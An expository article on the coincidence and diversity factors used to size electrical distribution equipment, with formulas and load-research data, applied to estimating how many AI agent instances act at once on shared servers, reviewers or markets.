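# Coincidence and diversity factors as templates for measuring correlated behavior among AI agent instances

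## How power engineers measure and plan for simultaneous demand

The coincidence factor and its reciprocal, the diversity factor, are ratios that describe how much customers' peak demands overlap in time. Customers on a shared line seldom reach their highest demand together, so the line needs much less capacity than the sum of their individual peaks. Electrical engineers use the two factors to estimate the shared peak, then choose cables, transformers and substations to match. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools, raise a similar planning problem. Many copies of one model can run at once, and the people who provide servers, markets or review teams for them have to plan for how many will act together.

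*Design of Low Voltage Domestic Connections* (Pope and Treasure, 2022) sets out the rules by which National Grid's British distribution company connects houses. When engineers choose the cable and fuse for a single three-bedroom house with gas heating and no car charger, they assume a maximum demand of 11.4 kW. One hundred such houses add up to 1,140 kW, but engineers plan the substation that feeds them all for only 1.7 kW per house, or 170 kW in total. A transformer sized for 1,140 kW would use less than a fifth of its capacity even at the yearly peak.

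### The terms

Wang, in *EE455 Introduction to Energy Distribution Systems*, a lecture course at Iowa State University, defines demand as load averaged over a specific period, called the demand interval. A demand figure should include this interval, as in "The 15 min kW demand is 100 kW". A customer's individual maximum demand is the highest of these averages over a day, a week or a year.

There are then two ways to add customers up. An engineer can take each customer's own maximum, whenever it came, and sum them. That total is the maximum non-coincident demand. Or the engineer can sum the customers' loads interval by interval, which gives the diversified demand, and pick out the highest value, the maximum diversified demand. The factors compare the two totals:

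coincidence factor = maximum diversified demand ÷ maximum non-coincident demand

diversity factor = maximum non-coincident demand ÷ maximum diversified demand

A coincidence factor of 1 means that all the customers peak in the same interval. Instead of this ratio, British planners often use the after-diversity maximum demand (ADMD), such as the 1.7 kW above. Pope and Treasure define ADMD as the demand assumed for a property when the substation or circuit reaches its peak.

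Handbooks use these names inconsistently. The Electrical Installation Guide's *Estimation of actual maximum kVA demand* gives the International Electrotechnical Commission's definitions, which match the ones here, but notes that practitioners mostly say "diversity factor" when they mean the coincidence factor. The guide's own tables follow the practitioners, and the one for blocks of flats lists "diversity factors" that run from 1 down to 0.38. Some designers call the coincidence factor the "simultaneity factor". Whatever the column heading, a value above 1 is a diversity factor and a value below 1 is a coincidence factor.

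Wang's smallest example has four customers on one transformer, with demand measured in 15-minute intervals. The first customer's demand peaks at 6.18 kW at 13:15, and the other three peak at other hours. Summed interval by interval, the four loads peak at 16.16 kW at 17:30. If we assume for simplicity that each of the other three customers also peaked at 6.18 kW, the non-coincident total would be 24.72 kW, the coincidence factor would be 16.16 ÷ 24.72 = 0.65, and the diversity factor would be 1.53.

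Diversity on this scale does not keep a small transformer from overloading. Manufacturers rate transformers in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), which run somewhat higher than kilowatts because not all the current in an alternating supply does useful work. Wang assumes a ratio of kilowatts to kVA of 0.9, so 16.16 kW becomes 17.96 kVA. The transformer is rated at 15 kVA, so it carries about 120 percent of its rating for a quarter of an hour.

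### From the factor to the transformer

In practice the engineer begins with the individual peaks, which the utility may never have metered. Some utilities estimate them from monthly energy use, which is on every bill. They put demand meters on a sample of similar homes and fit a line that relates peak to energy. In one of Wang's worked problems, the line is 0.2 kW plus 0.008 kW for every kilowatt-hour used in the month, so a home that used 1,523 kWh has an estimated peak of 12.4 kW.

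The first of three transformers on a side line serves five homes of this kind. Their estimated peaks are 12.4, 13.4, 16.1, 12.9 and 11.9 kW, which sum to 66.7 kW, or 74 kVA. The diversity factor for a group of five is about 2.2, so the engineer plans for roughly 30 kW, or 34 kVA. The available ratings are 25, 37.5 and 50 kVA. Wang chooses the 25 kVA unit for these homes and accepts that it will run at 135 percent of its rating at the peak; the six homes on the next transformer get 37.5 kVA and the seven on the last get 50. The overload is acceptable because transformers heat up slowly, and a short overload wears one out a little sooner without destroying it. The diversity factor estimates the peak, but the planner decides separately how much of that peak the equipment should cover, based on the harm an overload would do.

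The individual peaks of all 18 homes on the side line add up to 265.8 kW, while their combined peak is 92.9 kW, giving a diversity factor of 2.86. The table compares values from Wang's slides, converted to coincidence factors, with a French standard for blocks of flats.

| Customers in the group | Wang | Electrical Installation Guide, French flats without electric heating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
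| 13 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 25 | – | 0.46 |
| 70 or more | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The French figures are higher at every size, probably because a national standard has to be safe for buildings that nobody has metered, while Wang's come from the records of a single system. Both columns fall steeply at first and then flatten. Wang's diversity factor levels off at 3.20 from 70 customers onward, so an engineer can predict a large feeder's peak by adding up its customers' maximum demands and dividing by 3.2.

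The coincidence factor falls as a group grows because larger groups are less likely to draw their heavy loads all at once. If each home draws a heavy load in one quarter-hour out of twenty, at random and independently of the others, three homes will all draw it in the same quarter-hour about four times a year. Their coincidence factor over a year is therefore 1, which is also what the French standard prescribes for groups of two to four. Fifty such homes will practically never all draw it at once. On average two or three do, and in the worst quarter-hour of a typical year about eleven do, for a factor of 0.22. Real homes are not independent, because people come home, cook and switch on lights at similar hours, and the effect of these shared habits does not average out as the group grows.

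The coincidence factor also has a floor because a group's peak can never be lower than its average, so equipment that runs steadily offers little diversity. Engineers measure steadiness with the load factor, the ratio of average to maximum demand. Wang's first customer, who used 58.96 kWh over the day, has a load factor of 40 percent. The Tri-Service Electrical Working Group's *UFC 3-501-03N Load Demand Analyses* (2009), which preserves part of a 1988 US military handbook, gives coincidence factors for groups of 100 or more loads based on their load factor. For buildings with a load factor of 20 percent, the coincidence factor is 59 percent at sites that work a 40-hour week and 48 percent at sites that work 60 hours. At a load factor of 100 percent, it is 100 percent.

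These look-ups are meant for groups in which no single member dominates. In the handbook's sample calculation for a naval site, one aircraft repair shop has a maximum demand of 2,890 kW, while the next largest entry has 222 kW. The table would give the shop a coincidence factor of about 0.64, but the handbook uses 0.95 because the site's peak will occur at about the same time as the shop's.

The same handbook then adds a margin of 6 percent for losses in the wires and calls for an allowance for load growth, particularly from heavy additions such as air conditioning. According to the Dutch firm Phase to Phase, designers of low-voltage networks increasingly hedge against an uncertain future by laying the thickest cables and installing the largest distribution transformer, for example one of 630 kVA. The coincidence factor then has little influence on what gets built.

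### Three choices behind every factor

A coincidence factor depends on the population, the time interval, and the unit of demand used to calculate it.

The coincidence factor depends most on the population of customers. The French values apply to flats without electric heating. Where residents heat with storage units, which charge on cheap electricity at night, the recommended factor is 0.8 for any number of customers. For a block of 25 flats with 6 kVA each, that raises the required supply from 69 kVA to 120 kVA. The increase is even larger under Pope and Treasure's rules. In their worked example, a three-bedroom house with a 5 kW heat pump, a 3 kW back-up heater and a car charger has an ADMD of 11.88 kW and an individual maximum of 15.88 kW. That implies a coincidence factor of 0.75, compared with 0.15 for the gas-heated house without a charger. Cold weather turns on the heating in every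 house on the street at once, and a price that all the houses receive can do the same.

The estimate also depends on which group of homes the engineer starts from. For the side line with 18 homes, Wang shows a second method that divides the 92.9 kW at the head of the line among the transformers in proportion to their ratings. The first transformer's share is 20.6 kW, about a third less than the 30 kW calculated from its own five homes. The smaller figure estimates the transformer's load when the whole line peaks, while the larger one estimates the transformer's own peak, which may come at another hour. An engineer who used the smaller figure to size the transformer would undersize it. For groups of fewer than 20 homes, Pope and Treasure advise adding the individual maximums instead of the ADMDs, because the sum of the ADMDs is likely to be too low.

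A longer averaging interval lowers individual peaks more than the combined peak. A 9 kW electric shower that runs for five minutes averages 3 kW over 15 minutes and 0.75 kW over an hour. On a street of 100 homes, other people's showers fill the rest of the hour, so the combined demand falls much less. Hourly data therefore tend to produce a higher coincidence factor than 15-minute data from the same homes over the same period. The length of the record also matters, because a year contains rarer coincidences than a day does.

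Kilowatts and kilovolt-amperes differ by a modest and fairly stable ratio, so the choice of unit matters less than what the factor multiplies. By definition, the factor applies to the sum of individual maximum demands. In the guide's example of the 25 flats, however, the designer multiplies the installed load, 150 kVA, by 0.46. Installed load is usually larger than any demand a household reaches. Applying a factor estimated from metered peaks to installed ratings would therefore oversize the cable, and the opposite mistake would undersize it.

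Because the factors describe populations, they go out of date when the population changes. NIE Networks (2023), the electricity network operator in Northern Ireland, revised its ADMD for new homes to account for heat pumps and car chargers. It first proposed a fixed value for each of three house types, which would have added £714 to the connection cost of each home on one 98-home site. After consultation it adopted a single curve, on which the ADMD per home declines as the number of homes grows. One respondent objected that the trials behind the values dated from 2015 and 2018 and that the technology had since changed. In *Connections* (2025), a briefing for other network operators, National Grid backed further work on agreed ADMD values, partly because of heat pumps, 32-amp car chargers, modern tariffs and more extreme weather.

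### The counterpart for AI agents

An agent instance is one running copy of an AI model with its own instructions, tools and task. The model is a large file of learned numbers, called weights, and a provider can run thousands of instances from that file at once. The deployer is the company or person who uses the instances, writes their instructions and decides which systems they may access. Models that share a developer, a base model or a training lineage form a model family, so two deployers who bought different products may be running closely related models.

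For AI agent instances, the equivalent of the transformer is whatever resource they share. Computing load falls on servers. When agents need a person's approval before acting, their requests go to human reviewers, who can read only a limited number per hour. Agents that trade share the market's depth, meaning the volume of standing orders that can absorb their trades without a large move in price. When many instances make the same error at once, the load falls on the people who respond to incidents. Anyone who decides how many servers to rent or how many reviewers to hire is assuming some coincidence factor for the instances, even if they have never estimated one.

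## Formulas that connect correlation to the size of the peak

When customers become more alike, an old table such as Wang's no longer gives their correct coincidence factor. A formula helps because it puts the causes of the peak in separate terms. Engineers developed these formulas over 85 years, first for one customer's demand, then for groups of independent customers, and finally for groups whose demands are correlated. Almost the same algebra applies to AI agents.

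### One customer's peak

Velander's formula estimates a customer's peak demand P from the energy E that the customer uses in a year:

P = aE + b√E

Velander published the formula in 1935, in an article on how a power company should divide its fixed costs among its subscribers. The constants a and b differ by type of customer, and engineers fit them to meter records. *Improved peak load estimation from single and multiple consumer categories* (Fürst, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows where the two terms come from.

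They treat a customer's hourly demand as a normally distributed random variable with mean m and standard deviation σ. A normal variable has no upper limit, so the engineer lets a high percentile stand for the peak:

P = m + Kσ

With K = 3, demand exceeds this "peak" in about 12 hours of the year. The mean is the annual energy divided by the number of hours, m = E/T, with T = 8,760. For σ, the derivation needs an assumption: within one type of customer, the variance σ² is proportional to the mean. A customer who uses four times as much energy then has a standard deviation only twice as large, as would happen if the larger customer simply owned four times as many independent appliances. Writing q² for the ratio of variance to mean gives σ = q√(E/T), and therefore

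P = E/T + Kq√(E/T)

This is Velander's formula with a = 1/T and b = Kq/√T.

In a household example from Phase to Phase, a is 0.00023, b is 0.023 and the home uses 4,500 kWh a year. This makes aE 1.04 kW and b√E 1.54 kW, for a peak of 2.58 kW. This value of a is about twice 1/8,760 because the firm averages demand over the busy hours rather than the whole year. A normal distribution is a reasonable approximation of household demand within one busy hour, though no single normal distribution fits the whole day.

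### Many independent customers

Rusck's 1956 article, in the journal of the Swedish manufacturer ASEA, extends this reasoning to N customers who are alike and independent. Their means add up to Nm. The variances of independent variables also add, to Nσ², so the group's standard deviation is √N·σ and its peak is Nm + K√N·σ. The individual peaks sum to N(m + Kσ). Dividing the group's peak by this sum, and writing c1 for a single customer's ratio of average to peak demand, m/(m + Kσ), gives the coincidence factor:

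c(N) = c1 + (1 − c1)/√N

The ratio c1 is the load factor measured over the busy hours, and the coincidence factor cannot fall below it. As the group grows, only the excess of the peak per customer over the average load shrinks, in proportion to 1/√N. The household above has a c1 of 0.40. One hundred such homes have a coincidence factor of 0.46, so their combined peak is about 119 kW, while their individual peaks add up to 258 kW. Phase to Phase puts c1 at about 0.2 for most groups of customers. For public lighting, the coincidence factor is close to 1 at any group size because the lamps all switch on together.

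### Many correlated customers

Rusck's formula rests on independence, meaning that a heavy draw by one customer gives no information about what the others are doing. The correlation ρ between two customers measures how far this fails. It is 0 when their demands are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in step. Fürst and colleagues kept Rusck's derivation but gave every pair of customers the same ρ. The variance of the group's demand then has N terms of σ², one for each customer, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. It comes to Nσ²(1 + ρ(N − 1)), and the coincidence factor becomes

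c(N) = c1 + (1 − c1)·√((1 + ρ(N − 1))/N)

When ρ = 0, this reduces to Rusck's formula, and when ρ = 1, the factor is 1 for a group of any size. For ρ between 0 and 1, the fraction under the root approaches ρ as the group grows, so the factor levels off at c1 + (1 − c1)√ρ. The table gives the factor for c1 = 0.25.

| Correlation ρ | 10 customers | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | No limit on size |
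|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For 1,000 customers, a correlation of 0.1 raises the factor from 0.27 to 0.49, so the planner needs 78 percent more capacity. Even ρ = 0.01 matters at this size, because its square root is 0.1. In a group of ten, ρ = 0.01 moves the factor only from 0.49 to 0.50. A pilot with ten members could look independent while the full population of 1,000 would need a fifth more capacity than Rusck's formula gives. On household meters in Gothenburg, Fürst and colleagues found that adding ρ cut the error in the estimated factor by 76 to 96 percent.

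### The effective number and the variance floor

In the table, ten independent customers have the same factor as 1,000 customers with a correlation of 0.1. Statisticians express this equivalence as an effective number:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Replacing N in Rusck's formula with the effective number gives exactly the formula of Fürst and colleagues. The denominator, 100.9 in this example, is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. A pollster who interviews people in clusters, such as several members of each household, learns less than from the same number of independent interviews, and the design effect measures how much less.

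Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply the same correction to teams of language-model agents that vote on an answer. If each vote is right with probability p, a single vote has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N votes has variance p(1 − p) divided by the effective number. If the correlation ρ settles above zero as N grows, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Bertalanič and Fortuna also prove that the effective number keeps growing in proportion to N only if ρ falls at least as fast as 1/N. Starting more copies of the same model with the same instructions gives no reason to expect ρ to fall.

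For AI agents that trade, the same expression appears as a floor under the variance. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's action into two parts. One part responds to the gap between the market price and the asset's true value. The other is a remainder that the gap does not explain, such as a reaction to recent trends or to the wording of the news. Each agent's remainder averages to zero, so the remainders of many independent agents would cancel out. If each remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, the population's average remainder has variance

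(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As the population grows, the term (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks toward zero, while ρσ² stays the same and sets a floor on the variance. The two terms add up to σ² divided by the effective number of agents, so the variance floor and the levelling-off of the coincidence factor are the same result. In a panel of seven language models, the floor was 0.010 and the variance of a single model was 0.021. The ratio implies a ρ of about 0.48, at which even an unlimited number of such models would count as only about two independent ones.

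### Three sources of correlation

A single ρ does not tell the planner what to change. Ross and colleagues therefore divide the remainder into three components. Agents of the same model family share one, which comes from their architecture and training. All agents share another, which comes from their environment, whichever family they belong to. The last belongs to each agent alone. If the components are unrelated to one another, their variances add up to σ², and the correlations follow directly:

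- between two agents of the same family, ρ is the family share plus the environment share of the variance;
- between two agents of different families, ρ is the environment share alone.

Suppose that the family accounts for 6 percent of the variance, the environment for 4 percent and the individual agent for 90 percent. A population of 1,000 agents from one family has ρ = 0.10 and an effective number of about 10. If the deployers draw equally on five families, most pairs have a correlation of only 0.04, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's formula for mixed groups gives an effective number of about 19. If every agent came from a different family, the effective number would still be only about 24, because mixing families can remove the family component but not the environmental one. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, the environmental component came mainly from the agents starting with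 identical portfolios, which made them run out of cash or stock at similar moments.

The decomposition assumes that the families are independent of one another apart from their shared environment. This is doubtful, because developers train on overlapping data and pursue similar goals. In the seven-model panel, sharing a provider did not significantly predict how correlated two models were, but their general capability did. Anything that models from different developers have in common acts like the environment component, so buying from more developers does not remove it.

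### Actions that an agent either takes or does not

Electrical demand is a quantity, but many of an agent's important actions are yes-or-no, such as whether it sells or whether it asks a person for approval. Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so two instances with the same instructions and the same input can act differently. For a given input, their actions are independent and equally probable. Across inputs, their actions are still correlated, because some inputs make the action likely for every instance and others make it unlikely.

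Household demand has the same structure, with the hour of the day playing the role that the input plays for AI instances. According to Phase to Phase, households' demands are independent within a single hour but dependent over a whole day, since nearly everyone uses little power at four in the morning and more in the evening.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out this structure at NASA's Langley Research Center. They studied a safety technique in which separate programmers write the same program and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs, in the hope that the programmers will make independent mistakes. They defined θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program fails on input x, and showed that the programs fail independently only if θ is the same for practically every input. They illustrated this with two similar coins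 that each show tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent.

The correlation for agent instances follows in the same way. Let θ(x) be the probability that an instance acts on input x, and let p be the average of θ over all inputs. On a given input, two instances both act with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, that probability exceeds the independent value p² by exactly the variance of θ. A yes-or-no variable with average p has variance p(1 − p), and dividing one by the other gives

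ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

For the two coins, ρ = 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk* (Frey and McNeil, 2003) gives the same formula for companies that default on their loans, with the state of the economy in place of the input.

Even a small ρ can greatly increase the number of programs a majority vote needs to reach a given failure rate. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, a program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, no input causes more than 10 percent of programs to fail, and ρ is about 0.03. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with this distribution of failures across inputs it takes seventeen.

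Bertalanič and Fortuna's data show that copies of a model that never communicate can be strongly correlated simply because they face the same questions. Thirty copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered difficult multiple-choice questions, then revised their answers after reading irrelevant text from other questions, so no copy could influence another. Across questions, the correlation between two copies in being right or wrong was 0.79. After an adjustment for each question's difficulty, measured by the share of copies that initially answered it correctly, the correlation was 0.04. When the copies could read one another's answers, the adjusted correlation was 0.74, because contagion had added to the common cause. The adjustment is rough, and on a set of graduate-level science questions it produced a negative correlation for the copies that read irrelevant text. The drop from 0.79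 to 0.04 is still large enough to show the effect of shared questions.

### Equal correlations, unequal peaks

The formulas so far estimate the peak from ρ. For yes-or-no actions, this estimate can be badly wrong because populations with the same p and ρ can have very different peaks. For example, 1,000 instances that each act on 1 percent of inputs, with a correlation of 0.05, have an effective number of about 20 however the correlation arises.

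Suppose the correlation comes from a rare trigger. A small fraction w of inputs makes every instance act, and on all other inputs each instance acts independently with the same low probability. With an average probability of acting p = 0.01, the variance of θ is 0.9801·w/(1 − w). A correlation ρ of 0.05 requires a variance of 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000495, so w is about one input in 1,980. On such an input all 1,000 instances act at once, and on every other input each acts with probability 0.0095. As a rule of thumb, the trigger's frequency is ρ times p.

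When θ varies smoothly from input to input, a common choice is the beta distribution, a two-parameter family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the correlation it produces is 1/(a + b + 1). Setting a = 0.19 and b = 18.81 gives a mean of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.05, the same as before. The probability that θ exceeds one half, so that a majority of instances can be expected to act, is then about 7 in 100 million. With 1,000 instances, the share that acts varies randomly around θ, which raises the probability of a majority only to about 8 in 100 million. A majority acts together roughly 7,000 times more often under the rare trigger than under the beta distribution.

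The table compares the populations at two levels of rarity. It includes a calculation that uses the normal distribution, as the load formulas do.

| How the 1,000 instances behave | Acting together, once in 100 inputs | Acting together, once in about 2,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, ρ = 0 | 18 | 22 |
| Normal approximation, ρ = 0.05 | 62 | 84 |
| Beta-distributed θ, ρ = 0.05 | 110 | 220 |
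| Rare trigger, ρ = 0.05 | 17 | 1,000 |

At one input in 100, the population with the trigger has about the same peak as the independent one, and the beta population has the highest peak. At one input in 2,000, the trigger population's peak is higher than the beta population's. The normal approximation is too low for both correlated populations at this rarer level, by a factor of more than two for the beta population and about twelve for the trigger population. If someone used it to size a team of human reviewers for the trigger population, the team could handle 84 simultaneous requests but would eventually receive 1,000.

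Credit analysts have argued over how much the choice of distribution matters in practice. Frey and McNeil compared four smooth distributions of default probability with the same average p and correlation ρ. They found that the four diverge only beyond about the 99th percentile, and concluded that the choice among them is of minor importance once p and ρ are fixed. A lender who looks at one outcome a year may accept that, but a fleet of agents can meet thousands of inputs in a day, so an event with a probability of one in 2,000 is routine. The four distributions also don't include a trigger that makes all borrowers default together. *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (2024) recounts a further objection, that models with normal dependence cannot reproduce the clusters of defaults seen in bad times.

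Frey and McNeil also prove that in a large portfolio, the share of companies that default is almost exactly the default probability that the state of the economy produces, and adding more companies brings no further diversification. For a large population of agent instances, the share that acts on input x is therefore close to θ(x), and the peak share over a day is close to the highest θ(x) among that day's inputs. This highest value is the quantity to estimate in place of ρ, because two populations with the same ρ can have very different highest values, as the table shows. Eckhardt and Lee similarly found that as the number of programs in a majority vote grows, the chance that the majority fails approaches the probability of meeting an input on which more than half of all programmers would fail. They doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture this.

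### Assumptions that only data can check

The load formulas treat all pairs as equally correlated. If the members have equal variances, this assumption doesn't affect the variance of the total, which depends only on the average correlation, but it can greatly affect the estimated peak. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 instances have identical instructions and always act together, while the other 900 act independently of them and of each other. Each instance acts on 1 percent of inputs. The average correlation is only 0.01, and the normal approximation predicts that the number of instances acting together will reach about 34 on one input in 100. The actual total on one input in 100 is about 109, consisting of the 100 identical instances and about 9 of the others.

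The normal distribution is also an approximation that suits large groups of small, unrelated loads. Phase to Phase reports a Dutch study in which 20 percent of the connections on low-voltage lines accounted for half the load at peak moments, and concludes that such lines serve too few customers for the normal distribution to apply. Fürst and colleagues similarly found that their normal model gives biased estimates for groups of fewer than five homes.

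Planners can handle loads that respond to a common signal by taking them out of the formula. In one example from Phase to Phase, ten detached houses without heat pumps draw at most 24 amperes per phase from their shared cable. Heat pumps with back-up heaters can all run at once on a cold evening, so the planner adds their full 128 amperes with a coincidence factor of 1, for a total of 152. Rusck's formula still applies to the 24 amperes, but it has little effect on the total. A similar method for agents could use one estimate for actions that vary independently and a separate allowance for inputs that trigger every instance at once.

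That allowance requires knowing which inputs those are and how often they occur, and the formulas don't include either. Sampling ordinary inputs may not help much. If a trigger occurs once in 1,980 inputs, a test with 500 random inputs misses it 78 percent of the time. The tester would then estimate a ρ of about zero for a population in which all 1,000 instances will eventually act at once.

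## Measurements of real customers and devices

Electricity companies use load research to measure how their customers' demands overlap. They record the demand of a small sample of customers at short intervals, then apply the results to all customers of the same kind. Seventy years of these records show how far customers' demands are from being independent, and how much the result depends on the method of measurement.

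### Farms, saunas and houses

Altman and Jebe (1955), in *Load Characteristics of Southeastern Iowa Farms Using Electric Ranges*, used 14 sets of meters to measure demand on 42 farms. They included only farms with electric ranges because they wanted a fairly uniform group. For each of seven power suppliers, they chose one township at random from the four nearest its office, then six farms at random from those with ranges in that township. In every second month from May 1952 to March 1953, the suppliers rotated the meters so that each farm had a set for one week. The meters recorded average demand over each 15-minute interval.

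The highest combined demand for the 38 farms in the final calculation was 82.0 kW, between 5:30 and 5:45 p.m. on a Tuesday in January. Their individual maximums totaled 225.3 kW, which gives a diversity factor of 2.75 and a coincidence factor of 0.36. Altman and Jebe attributed the overlap to shared routines. On nine farms with clothes dryers, 45 percent of the drying took place on Mondays. Between 9:00 and 9:15 a.m. on one Monday, those dryers drew 41 percent of their combined rating.

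The 82.0 kW figure for the 38 farms combines records from different weeks of a month. No more than 14 farms had meters in any one week, so Altman and Jebe added up the records as if they were simultaneous. A cold spell in one week would then raise only about a third of them. As a check, they compared groups of 13 farms metered in the same week with groups of 13 assembled from different weeks. The farms metered together had the higher peak every time; in July it was 2.17 kW per farm against 1.92 kW. They concluded that their method understates the peak by about 10 percent, which would put the factor for the 38 farms nearer 0.40. Pooling AI agents' logs from different days would hide the effects of shared causes in the same way.

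A larger project in Finland tested independence directly. Forty utilities began attaching hourly recorders to customers' meters in 1983 and eventually collected records from about 1,000 customers (Seppälä 1996, *Load research and load estimation in electricity distribution*). For the main analysis, researchers sorted 667 of the records into 46 classes, such as one-shift factories and houses with electric heating. They then calculated each class's average load and standard deviation at each hour, in proportion to a customer's annual energy use.

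Seppälä then drew random groups of up to eight customers from the same class. He calculated the load per customer that a group would exceed in only 0.5 percent of cases if its members were independent, and compared it with the recorded value. The calculated values were too low overall, by about 10 percent for most classes in groups of eight. He concluded that the assumption of independence was wrong.

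The clearest example is a class of homes with electric saunas, which typically draw about 6 kW. Finns tend to heat them at the same time, and utilities know the resulting "sauna peak" well. The figures here are for weekday evenings and a home that uses 10,000 kWh a year. For a single home, a normal distribution gives a level of 10.1 kW, while the recorded level is 14.9 kW. This error arises because a sauna makes the distribution lopsided, and independence plays no part in it. If the homes were independent, the error should shrink as the group grows and the lopsidedness averages out. In groups of eight, the calculation still gives only 4.9 kW per home against a recorded 7.1 kW, so the error stays at about 30 percent. The exact size of these errors is uncertain because Seppälä's procedure for drawing groups produced some erratic values.

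Fürst and colleagues measured the dependence with modern smart meters. They chose 100 houses in Gothenburg from each of three heating categories and collected three years of hourly data. After they removed faulty meters, 89 houses with direct electric heating, 87 with ground-source heat pumps and 41 with district heating remained. For each category and group size, they drew 1,000 random groups, measured each group's coincidence factor, and fitted Rusck's formula and their own to the results. Rusck's formula did not match the measured curve. Adding a correlation reduced the error by 76 to 96 percent, depending on the heating category.

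They also combined the categories in equal numbers. A common shortcut for mixed groups is to add up each category's peak, as if all the categories peaked in the same hour. In Gothenburg this overestimated the peak by 3 to 34 percent, depending on the group. A model with one correlation within each category and another between each pair of categories reduced the average error to between 0.2 and 3 percent. The spread of the errors around that average hardly changed, so the estimate for any particular street remained about as uncertain as before.

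Fürst and colleagues fitted the formulas to all of their data and kept none for testing, so these results describe how well the formulas fit that data. The largest groups also overlap heavily. Each mixed group of 120 houses contains 40 with district heating, and only 41 such houses had usable meters, so the 1,000 random groups of that size include nearly the same district-heated houses.

### Heating, water boilers and car chargers

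According to Seppälä, electric heating load rises by about 4 percent for each degree Celsius drop in outdoor temperature, and in a Finnish winter the temperature can change by 20 degrees within a few days. A drop of that size could therefore raise heating demand by about 80 percent in every electrically heated house in a region. The Gothenburg results for heat pumps are consistent with this. Rusck's formula failed for those houses, as it did for the other two categories, and outdoor temperature is the most likely shared cause.

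The Finnish records include homes where a timer switches on the water boiler late in the evening. In Seppälä's table for this class, the level that the load exceeds in 0.5 percent of cases falls from 7.9 kW for a single home to 4.5 kW per home in groups of four, then stays between 4.2 and 4.5 kW up to groups of eight. He nevertheless writes that the peak per home does not fall as the group grows. Most of the remaining peak is the average load at that hour, about 2.8 kW, which the timers produce in every home.

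The best-known low coincidence factors for electric cars come from simulation rather than from metering local power lines. *Coincidence Factors for Domestic EV Charging from Driving and Plug-in Behavior* (Bollerslev, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) found that the factor for 11 kW home chargers drops below 25 percent once a group has more than 50 cars. The study took arrival times and distances from the Danish National Travel Survey, in which people describe one day of travel. It took the probability that a driver plugs in on arrival from the recorded behavior of more than 10,000 Nissan Leafs with 24 kWh batteries.

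Each simulated car repeated one weekday journey from the survey for 60 days, and the researchers discarded the first ten days. Once plugged in, a car charged at full power until its battery was full. The researchers assembled 1,000 random groups of cars for each group size. For each group, they found the power level that the group's combined charging exceeded only 0.5 percent of the time. They then found the value that only 0.5 percent of these levels exceeded, and divided it by the chargers' total rated power to get the factor.

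The simulation assumes that neighbors are independent, so any similarity between them is coincidental. Bollerslev and colleagues acknowledge that drivers on a real street may have more similar journeys than drivers drawn from the whole country, which would raise the factor. They also leave out charging that responds to prices. Their result therefore shows how little the cars' charging overlaps when it depends only on drivers' separate routines.

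They also review a British study that is closer to direct metering. It recorded more than 68,000 charging events by 221 drivers with 3.6 kW chargers, then drew from those records at random to build groups of different sizes. The factor was below 40 percent for groups of more than 50 cars and 33 percent for 1,000 cars. This roughly matches the Danish simulation, where 100 cars on 3.7 kW chargers have a factor a little under 40 percent.

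The combined peak can rise even as the coincidence factor falls. When the simulated chargers go from 3.7 to 11 kW, the factor for 100 cars falls to 20 percent, because each car finishes sooner and overlaps with fewer others, but the peak rises from 133 to 220 kW. With 22 kW chargers, the factor is only 13 percent and the peak is 286 kW. Comparing factors between populations therefore also requires comparing the individual peaks that the factors multiply.

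### Splitting a population into groups

The factor also depends on how the analyst divides the customers. Gálvez, Martos Venturini and Mondrzak (2026), in *Coincidence-Maximizing Customer Clustering Using Smart Meter Data*, used the records of 27,654 customers in Spain, Australia, Switzerland and Japan to find groups whose members peak together. On each day they calculate a coincidence factor for every group, then average the factors with weights, so that a group counts in proportion to the sum of its members' individual peaks. With these weights the average simplifies to

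weighted factor = sum of the groups' peaks ÷ sum of all customers' individual peaks

Splitting a group leaves the denominator of this fraction unchanged, while the numerator can only rise or stay the same, because each part can peak at a different time. Suppose one customer draws 5 kW in the morning and 1 kW in the evening, and another does the reverse. As one group they peak at 6 kW, so their factor is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. As two groups of one they peak at 5 kW each, so the weighted factor is 10 ÷ 10 = 1, even though the peak load on their shared cable is still 6 kW.

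Any population has a factor of 1 if every customer is a separate group, so Gálvez and colleagues compare methods only at the same number of groups. For the same reason, a report that gave a separate factor for each company's AI agents would show a higher average than one that pooled them, even if the agents' behavior were the same in both.

Splitting customers at random has little effect on the factor while the groups stay large. In the Spanish panel, the weighted factor was 44.5 percent with five random groups and 45.3 percent with forty. Sorting customers by when they peak has a much larger effect. Gálvez and colleagues first group customers by how often they peak at each time of day. They then find when each group peaks on each day, and move each customer to the group at whose peak times that customer draws the most power. They repeat the last two steps until the factor stops improving.

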